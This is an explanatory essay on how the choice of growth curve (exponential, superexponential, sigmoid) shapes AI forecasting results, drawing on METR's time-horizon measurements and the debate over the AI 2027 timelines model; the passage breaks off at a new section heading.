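# Functional form choices as hidden subjective inputs in AI forecasting models

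## What is a model's functional form, and how does it differ from a parameter?

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate dates, growth rates or probabilities, such as the year in which AI systems could take over all the programming at the company that builds them. Some forecasts draw on people's judgements, through methods such as expert surveys and prediction markets. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count both among the field's main methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Other forecasts are calculated using a model.

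Such a model consists of equations, parameters and data. The data are measurements of what has already happened. The equations state how the model's quantities depend on one another, and the parameters are the numbers in the equations, which the forecaster estimates from the data or, where data are lacking, guesses. A functional form is the kind of equation that links the quantities, before anyone has put numbers into it. For example, "AI performance doubles at regular intervals" describes a functional form, and the length of the interval, say four months, is a parameter. Forecasters choose both, and their choice of form can determine much of the forecast before they set the parameters. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) similarly notes that building a computational model involves many choices informed by expert judgment, each of which can make the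 model less realistic.

Trend extrapolation, the simplest of the three kinds of model that matter most for this question, extends a measured series into the future. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a simple example. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the growth rate stays constant, and the forecasters concede that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually flattened out.

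Models of AI speeding up AI research add a feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The modeller has to write an equation for each step. Economic growth models come from an older literature and derive an economy's output from labour, capital and technology. In one version, semi-endogenous growth, technology comes from research effort, but each further advance takes more effort. These kinds of model can be combined, as in Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, which both use a semi-endogenous growth equation for AI-assisted research.

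### The time horizon

These models often use a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, they fitted an S-shaped curve predicting its chance of success from task length, then found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. Across the leading systems, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of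 four months.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. An AI that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do any professional's day of work. Long horizons are hard to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks take humans far longer, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

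Even the measurement assumes a functional form. METR's fitted curve makes a task's difficulty for an AI a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If some doublings take more progress than others, it is less obvious that they should arrive at a steady rate.

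### A worked example

Suppose the leading AI system has a time horizon of 2 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon must double ten times, since 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the functional form determines how long the other nine take.

If every doubling takes as long as the first, growth is exponential and the answer is 10 × 4 = 40 months.

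If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is superexponential, meaning that it eventually outruns every exponential because doublings keep getting faster. The ten doublings then take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months.

Even if it continues forever, this sum adds up to only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time the exponential takes for ten. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called singular growth.

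The forecaster might also expect a ceiling and use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon after *t* months is 1,000 / (1 + 499 × 2^(−t/4)), so it never reaches 2,048 hours.

| Assumption | Horizon after 12 months | After 24 months | After 40 months | Reaches 2,048 hours | Same, if the first doubling takes 3 to 5 months |
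|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 16 hours | 128 hours | 2,048 hours | month 40 | month 30 to 50 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 21 hours | about 830 hours | infinite | month 26 | month 20 to 33 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 hours | 16 hours | 114 hours | 672 hours | never | never |

The last column allows for uncertainty about the 4-month doubling time. Forecasters usually handle such uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn parameters to get a range of results. UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, a collection of passages from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), presents it as the simplest way to find out what uncertain inputs imply for a model's output. Here, the simulation might draw ten thousand doubling times evenly from the range of 3 to 5 months. Under the constant-doubling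 equation, the answers would spread evenly from 30 to 50 months, with 90% of them between 31 and 49. Ten million draws would estimate that range more precisely, but none would give 26 months or "never", because every run uses the same equation.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the set of structural assumptions, including functional forms, and θ is the set of parameters, whose meaning depends on S. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about θ when S is taken as given, while structural uncertainty is doubt about S itself. Draper observed that statisticians routinely report parameter uncertainty but report structural uncertainty much less often. They tend to search the data for a single best structure and then proceed as if they knew it was correct, which often makes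 their error bands too narrow.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives an idea of how large parameter uncertainty is in practice by carrying uncertainty about human completion times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, with constant doublings, a 10% change in the doubling time changes the answer by 4 months, and a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon, or 1.2 doublings, changes it by about 5 months. Both are much smaller than the 14-month gap between the exponential and superexponential answers, though the reanalysis covers only one source of error.

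Draper's own example is a 1980 exercise in which a working group at Stanford University ran ten leading econometric models of the oil market under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Under the group's reference scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper then redid the forecast with all twelve scenarios and an allowance for ordinary prediction error, which widened the range enough that $13 looked unlikely rather than impossible. About 40% of the variance in the new forecast came from differences between scenarios, another 40% from differences between models under the same scenario, and 20% from prediction error. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of inputs. However, the models presumably differed in their fitted numbers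 as well as their equations, so the share of variance between models doesn't measure the effect of structure alone.

Draper compares rival structures with each other. Kennedy and O'Hagan compare a single structure with the world. Even at the best parameter values a model's output will differ from the real process, and they call the gap model inadequacy (it also goes by the name of discrepancy). In simplified form, their remedy is to add a term for it:

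real process = model output at the best parameter values + δ.

They estimate δ by checking the model against observations, for instance from a nuclear release at Tomsk. An AI forecaster can do the same for past years, but has no observations yet for the years being forecast.

The slides for a Warwick talk, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), state the general result that fitting a model with the wrong structure also gives wrong parameter values, and that more data only makes the analyst surer of them. In the worked example, suppose that each doubling really does take 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time has seen the first five doublings, which took 16.4 months in all. The forecaster therefore estimates 3.3 months per doubling and predicts that the next five will take another 16.4 months, when they will take 9.7. Measuring the total more precisely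 narrows the error bar around 3.3 months but leaves the forecast almost seven months late. With clean data the forecaster would notice the intervals shrinking, but noise can easily hide a change of 10%.

### Turning a structure into a parameter

Whether an assumption is part of the functional form or a parameter depends on how the model is written. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 4 × (1 − q¹⁰) / (1 − q) months. With *q* = 0.9, this is the superexponential curve and the answer is 26 months. As *q* approaches 1, the answer approaches the exponential's 40 months. With *q* = 1.1, doublings get slower and the answer is 64 months. Choosing between these curves now means choosing a value of *q*, which a Monte Carlo simulation can draw at random along with the other parameters.

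Statisticians call this continuous model expansion. Draper illustrates it with Darwin's measurements of plant heights, which Ronald Fisher had analysed assuming that the errors followed the bell-shaped normal distribution. George Box and George Tiao later used a wider family of distributions with one extra number, α. Setting α = 0 gives the normal distribution, and other values give flatter or more peaked ones. Fisher had, in effect, placed all the probability on α = 0. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time likewise places all the probability on *q* = 1, perhaps without thinking of *q*. Economists have a similar device in the CES production function, where one number, the elasticity of substitution σ, sets how easily one input replaces another.

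The wider family is also a choice. When *q* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the horizon still eventually passes every finite target, so no value of *q* produces a ceiling. *q* also cannot describe doublings that speed up for two years and then slow down. The forecaster can add a ceiling as another parameter, but a critic can then ask for some other feature that the new family lacks.

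Draper shows why this process has no natural end. For ten yes-or-no observations, a model that allows for every possible pattern needs 1,023 numbers, whereas a model that treats the observations as independent tosses of the same coin needs one. Each extra observation roughly doubles the size of the general model, so the possible structures multiply much faster than the evidence for choosing among them. Every analyst, even one who mixes several forms in one forecast, therefore has to give most structures a probability of zero, which no data can later raise.

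### A strong claim and a weak claim

Saying that functional forms drive AI forecasts can mean two things. The stronger claim is that a form rules out some outcomes whatever its parameters, which anyone can check mathematically in simple cases. For example, a horizon with a constant doubling time stays finite at every date, however short the doubling time, but it becomes infinite at a finite date if each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, however small. A sigmoid rules out unlimited growth at every setting, but the height of its ceiling is a parameter. The 1,000-hour ceiling rules out a horizon of 2,048 hours. With a ceiling of 3,000 hours, the horizon reaches 2,048 hours in month 47.

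The weak claim is that changing the form moves the result more than changing the parameters does. Whether this holds depends on how far each could plausibly vary. In the worked example, switching to shortening doublings brings the date forward by 14 months, while varying the doubling time between 3 and 5 months moves it by 10 months either way. If the forecaster had allowed doubling times from 2 to 8 months, the exponential alone would have given dates 20 to 80 months away, and the parameter would have mattered more than the form.

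In one published case, changing the functional form and changing a parameter had effects of similar size. A forecaster who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced the model's superexponential trend in time horizons with a pure exponential and left the other parameters alone. This pushed the predicted date for full automation of coding five years later, to 2034. Using the more recent doubling time of about four months then brought the date forward four years, to 2030. The forecaster also doubted that the other parameters should have stayed the same, because the time horizon that corresponds to full automation of coding may be different if the trend is exponential.

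## What does the shape of a growth curve decide?

In trend extrapolation, forecasters extend a curve drawn against time alone. The curve has no terms for researchers, computing hardware or money, so its shape has to represent everything that might speed up or slow down progress. Forecasters mostly choose among linear, exponential, sigmoid and superexponential curves, each of which rules out some futures.

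### Linear, exponential and sigmoid growth

A linear curve adds the same amount every month. If a time horizon of 2 hours grows by half an hour a month, its first doubling takes 4 months, the second 8 and the third 16. The first ten doublings take 4,092 months in total, or 341 years. Linear growth has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls over time.

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every month, so it cannot level off, reach infinity at a finite date or permanently change its growth rate. The time to a target depends on the number of doublings left, so an error in the starting level matters much less than an error in the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was about eight doublings,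 or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

A sigmoid never passes its ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls as the curve nears the ceiling, and halfway up it is half what it was at the start. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the one before. The early part of the curve looks almost exponential, so forecasters can't estimate the ceiling well from early data and usually have to supply it themselves.

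Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the research behind the timing of the *AI 2027* scenario, fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. They wanted to estimate when the best AI score would rise from about 0.6 to 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and found that changing it to 1.75 or 2.25 moved the date by only half a year. But both alternatives are above the target, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach it. The forecasters defended their ceiling with METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, which are evidence about the tasks rather than about the curve. They used the fit only as a guide and entered their own date ranges into the simulation.

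The shape of a growth curve sometimes depends on the measure. A success rate cannot pass 100%, so it has to level off, while a time horizon has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that both shapes can come from the same underlying progress. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps and an AI fails each step independently with probability ε. Its success rate is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. With an error rate of 1%, that is 69 steps. Halving the error rate three times raises the horizon to 138, 277 and 554 steps, which is exponential growth. Over the same halvings, success on the original 69-step task rises from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%, which looks like the top of a sigmoid.

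### When every doubling is shorter than the last

Infinitely many curves are superexponential, and some never reach infinity. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Ten doublings then take less than 12 months, but the sum 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date.

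The curve in the earlier worked example, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, did reach infinity, after 40 months. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series, and the first *n* of them add up to

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/α. Solving for *n*, and using the fact that *n* doublings turn a starting horizon H₀ into H₀ × 2ⁿ, gives the curve itself:

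H(t) = H₀ / (1 − αt/T₀)ᵏ, where k = ln 2 / ln[1/(1 − α)].

At t = T₀/α, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the forecaster's target. After it, the bracket is negative and the formula generally gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as lengths of time.

### The April 2025 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic used this curve in the simpler of their two models to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of the leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They set α to 0.1. With the central doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, around the end of 2028.

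Lifland gave this curve a probability of 45%, gave a constant doubling time another 45%, and left 10% for doublings that each take 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. They also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, or about 250 hours. Applying the three curves to both targets, with the central doubling time and none of the model's other adjustments, gives these waiting times:

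| Each doubling takes | 250 hours | 20,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| the same time | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 months | 168 months | never |

One target is 80 times the other. Reaching the higher target takes eight years longer if each doubling is slower than the last, 28 months longer if every doubling takes the same time, and only 8 months longer if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecaster who has chosen the curve with ever-faster doublings therefore hardly needs to settle what a superhuman coder requires.

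The model then added a speed-up from AI's help with research. In Lifland's version, this help multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. Algorithms accounted for half of progress, and the other half, from computing power, got no speed-up. When the superhuman coder arrived, total progress would therefore be (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast, and a doubling that once took 4.5 months would take less than one. As titotal pointed out, this made even the runs labelled "exponential" superexponential in calendar time. The forecasters later added a note that the label applied before any automation of research.

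This speed-up also involved a structural choice, because its end points of 1.1 and 8.5 don't determine the path between them. The published code used their geometric mean as the halfway value, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. Correcting the formula changed none of the estimated parameters, but it moved the median arrival date nine months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

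### titotal's objection and the forecasters' reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the forecasters had fixed α at 10% in every run without explaining why. The time until the curve reaches infinity is inversely proportional to α, so it would be 90 months at 5% and 22.5 months at 20%. The simulation drew thousands of doubling times and targets, but its results did not reflect this uncertainty because α was fixed. By then Lifland had updated the model to let α vary. This moved the median by only about a month, although the range around a median can widen even when the median doesn't change.

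A Reddit user ran a more striking test by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a 60-billion-fold reduction that takes about 36 extra doublings to make up. With a constant doubling time, those doublings would take 161 months, more than 13 years. With shrinking doubling times, the entire series still fits into 45 months, and Lifland's 20,000-hour target moves only from month 37 to just before month 45. When the user ran the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs in which doubling times did not shrink.

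The AI Futures Project answered that this test changes the AI's starting horizon but not its doubling time, which should change too. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a far shorter horizon should have a far longer doubling time, so the whole curve should shift to the right. Extending the 10% rule backwards from a 15-minute horizon gives about 160 years for the 36 earlier doublings.

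That seems a good answer about the starting point, but not about the target. Given today's horizon and doubling time, the curve still passes every target within 45 months, including titotal's example of a trillion years.

titotal's broader complaint was that the forecasters had argued for acceleration in general and then used one particular accelerating curve. Another curve with three parameters fitted the past about equally well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the first was already infinite. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. They reached Jurkovic's target at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, except for a sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 hours, which never reached it.

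The forecasters largely accepted this point, conceding that the exact curve was a fairly arbitrary choice, a simple function picked without much study of the alternatives. However, they still considered some form of superexponential growth plausible, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. They also maintained that their conclusion still held. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after they corrected the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. If the conclusion was that 2027 is a serious possibility, it did still hold, but the model no longer made that date more likely than not. The forecasters' next model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median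 for full automation of coding three to five years later than in April, mainly because it treated research automation better.

### Should time horizons accelerate?

The best-known argument for acceleration comes from METR's original paper. Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%. No task is then too long for it, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the trend must at some point exceed every exponential.

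titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a task that takes a human infinitely long is not a task anyone can finish. The AI Futures Project's reply depends on what a horizon measures. If it measured intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, some tasks would always be out of reach. But METR measures how long humans take, so the AI only has to match humans at every length. An AI whose success rate levels off at 81% on very long tasks has an infinite 80% horizon, while one that levels off at 79% has a finite one. Infinity in this sense can be a small step, and it doesn't require unlimited ability.

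However, I think this argument is narrow, because it shows that the curve must bend before AGI arrives but not when the bending starts.

Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AGI arrives. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but expect the acceleration to be visible earlier. The argument also assumes that AGI arrives at some finite date, so they cannot use it to estimate that date.

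In a separate argument, the AI Futures Project expects later doublings of task length to need less progress because the skills involved carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. titotal expected the opposite, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might manage a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job calls for someone with years of experience.

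Even if the skills argument is right, it doesn't imply a constant α. Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others before working out what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve would reach infinity after 64 months at 7% and 15 months at 30%. Lifland tried other functions, found none that was both better and comparably simple, and kept the original form.

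Two other arguments mattered less. Horizons seemed to have doubled faster since 2024, but both sides agreed that this was weak evidence because a one-off gain or a new, faster exponential could equally explain it. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, after about seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. titotal replied that shrinking delays make public progress look faster than the underlying progress, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

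The step-by-step model from Fogelson and colleagues gives a reason to expect plain exponential growth. Errors typically fall as a power of training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the error rate halves and the horizon doubles at the same regular intervals. In this model, an infinite horizon would require an error rate of zero. But the model assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task, so it leaves out the ability to notice and repair mistakes, which the skills argument depends on. The model also explains the steadiness of the trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. In METR's paper, training compute doubles every six to ten months, so growth in compute alone would take more than three years to double the horizon, while METR observed a doubling time of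 seven months or less.

Measurements have been little help, because the arguments for acceleration mostly concern tasks that take weeks or years. Lifland expected the effect to become substantial at task lengths between weeks and months. Only 5 of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 took humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) had timed humans on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

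The forecasters expect each doubling to need less effective compute than the one before, where effective compute means the training compute that would give the same performance with a fixed year's methods. If effective compute grows more slowly, each doubling can still take as many months as the last. METR's researchers thought that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, and that automated research would speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. A curve drawn against time combines these effects into a single rate, so separating them requires equations for compute and research effort.

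## Can past data show which curve is right?

It is hard to tell which growth curve fits the measurements best, because they are few and rough. METR's trend has only one measurement for each leading AI system, and titotal had just 11 to work with in mid-2025. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and more for recent systems. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

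### How two curves can agree and then part

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 points, each with three parameters. One was the curve with steadily shrinking doublings. Its best fit has a horizon of 9.5 minutes at the start of the forecast in 2025, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%, so it reaches infinity after 0.3855 / 0.0838 = 4.6 years, shortly before 2030. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", makes the number of doublings a quadratic function of time:

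H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²), with *t* in years.

This curve also outruns every exponential eventually, but it stays finite at every date. With titotal's parameters, the two give these horizons:

| Years from the start | Shrinking doublings | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
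| 4 | 1.6 million hours | about 200 hours |
| 4.6 | infinite | about 700 hours |

In the last row, one curve gives infinity and the other about four working months. Five years before the start, both curves double about 1.2 times a year. At the start, one doubles 2.5 times a year and the other 2.2 times. Four years later, those rates are 19 and 3. A handful of noisy points can fix a curve's height, its slope and roughly how much it bends. These two curves differ in how the bend changes, which has little effect within the data but almost entirely determines the forecast a few years later.

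### What a good fit can establish

R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. METR's exponential has an R² of 0.98 on the logarithms of the horizons. Many rising curves would have a high R² on data that run from seconds to hours, so this is little evidence for the exponential without the same calculation for its rivals. METR did compare its exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, using systems from 2019 to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. These results rule out the straight line, but they don't count against every curve that reaches infinity, since titotal's does so and follows the points closely.

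Adding a parameter never worsens a least-squares fit, so statisticians penalize extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion, for example, adds 2 points per parameter to a score in which lower is better. With 15 data points, a third parameter improves the score only if it cuts the squared error by more than 1 − e^(−2/15), or about 12%. With 150 points, the threshold is about 1.3%.

Such penalties discourage forecasters from adding bends that only follow noise, and titotal agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to 11 points. But the penalties can't help choose between titotal's own two curves, which have three parameters each and so receive the same penalty. And when the exponential scores better after a penalty, that may only be because there are too few data to justify anything else.

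Another approach is to test a curve on results that were not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian did this for the curve that links an AI's chance of success to task length. They had nearly 6,000 pairs of tasks and AI systems, enough to show that their flexible curve predicts success better than METR's straight-line assumption. But their comparison doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't test the exponential trend over time, which still has only one data point per system.

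Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the trend itself. Moss fitted a model to all the task results at once, giving each task its own difficulty and letting AI ability follow one of four paths. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The alternatives were a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss then used a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model would predict each result from all the others. The four scores differed by about 6 points at most, too little to pick a winner, but the forecasts were far apart:

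| Path of AI ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
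| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This Bayesian fit started from a prior, the range of dates the analyst considered plausible, and updated it with the data. The data hardly changed this range, so the result reflected what the analyst had assumed. The data did carry some information, since the power law allowed growth slower than exponential and the fit did not support it. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly bent power law. When Moss added those results, the curves' scores came within about 3 points of each other, and a kink appeared around mid-2024 that no smooth curve fit well.

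Moss separately argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks of a given length are much harder than others. Statisticians working with METR disputed this, and one of them had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss estimated that even a tenfold error would shift the forecasts by only about a year. By comparison, replacing the straight line with the quadratic moves the 125-year date by two and a half years.

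Leave-one-out tests mainly measure how well a curve fills gaps, because most of the results held back have close neighbours among the results kept. But testing a forecast requires waiting for systems that did not exist when the forecaster chose the curve.

### Did horizons level off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, a claim that could be tested against later systems. METR had fitted a sigmoid to earlier data and found an inflection far in the future.

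Given the size of the horizons, these errors must be in squared minutes, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues scored both curves on errors in the horizon itself, the same measure they had minimised when fitting their sigmoid. METR had fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

The scale used to measure errors strongly affects which curve fits best. Suppose a curve gives 192 minutes for a system that METR measured at 160, and 8 minutes for one measured at 4. In raw minutes, the squared errors are 32² = 1,024 and 4² = 16, so the first miss counts 64 times as much as the second. In doublings, the misses are 0.26 and 1, or about 0.07 and 1 when squared, so the second counts about 14 times as much as the first. A curve fitted to raw minutes can therefore be badly wrong about every system before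 2024 with little effect on its total error, while a curve fitted to logarithms has to follow all the systems.

Choosing a scale is a structural assumption about errors. Raw minutes are suitable if errors are the same number of minutes at every horizon, and logarithms are suitable if errors are the same percentage. METR's errors are a factor of about 2 in either direction, which is closer to a constant percentage, so logarithms seem the better choice. Ge and colleagues warned that the two scores are not directly comparable and that they had tested the sigmoid on the same data they fitted it to.

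They said that data alone cannot rule out either shape, so they also made a theoretical argument. In their model, an AI's capability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and flattens after the last inflection point. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and it would end if the breakthroughs stopped. Their fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

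The simple sigmoid has fit later data poorly. A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling. METR measured a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The horizon at a June inflection would have been somewhat shorter, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its series. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end of that interval is above the sigmoid's implied ceiling.

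*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the technology news site The Information, reports that by November 2026 systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. So horizons did not level off after mid-2025. The two-part model also looks doubtful, because each part is a sigmoid, which can at most double after its inflection point, and both parts had reached that point by June 2026.

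These measurements can't refute the broader idea that horizons will eventually level off, because early data hardly constrain a sigmoid's ceiling and anyone can fit a new curve with a higher one. For example, when titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling for RE-Bench scores, the resulting curve implied that the best AI systems had almost reached it, which titotal did not believe.

Exponential forecasts also missed, but in the other direction. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours (a full working week). The long-run doubling time would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had already reached half of Cotra's figure. This counts against the slow long-run doubling time more than against the exponential form, because doubling every four months from Opus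 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025 gives about 39 hours a year later.

If the first of those doublings takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the answer is about 50 hours. METR's error bars are much wider than the gap between the two figures. A year of new measurements could rule out a four-hour ceiling but could not distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one.

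It is also unclear what the series measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI use in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from the models' general capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

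Results from METR's newer tasks suggest a similar gap. In one task, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). An exponential could therefore fit progress on tasks that a program can check but poorly predict progress on less tidy work.

### How much has Anthropic sped up?

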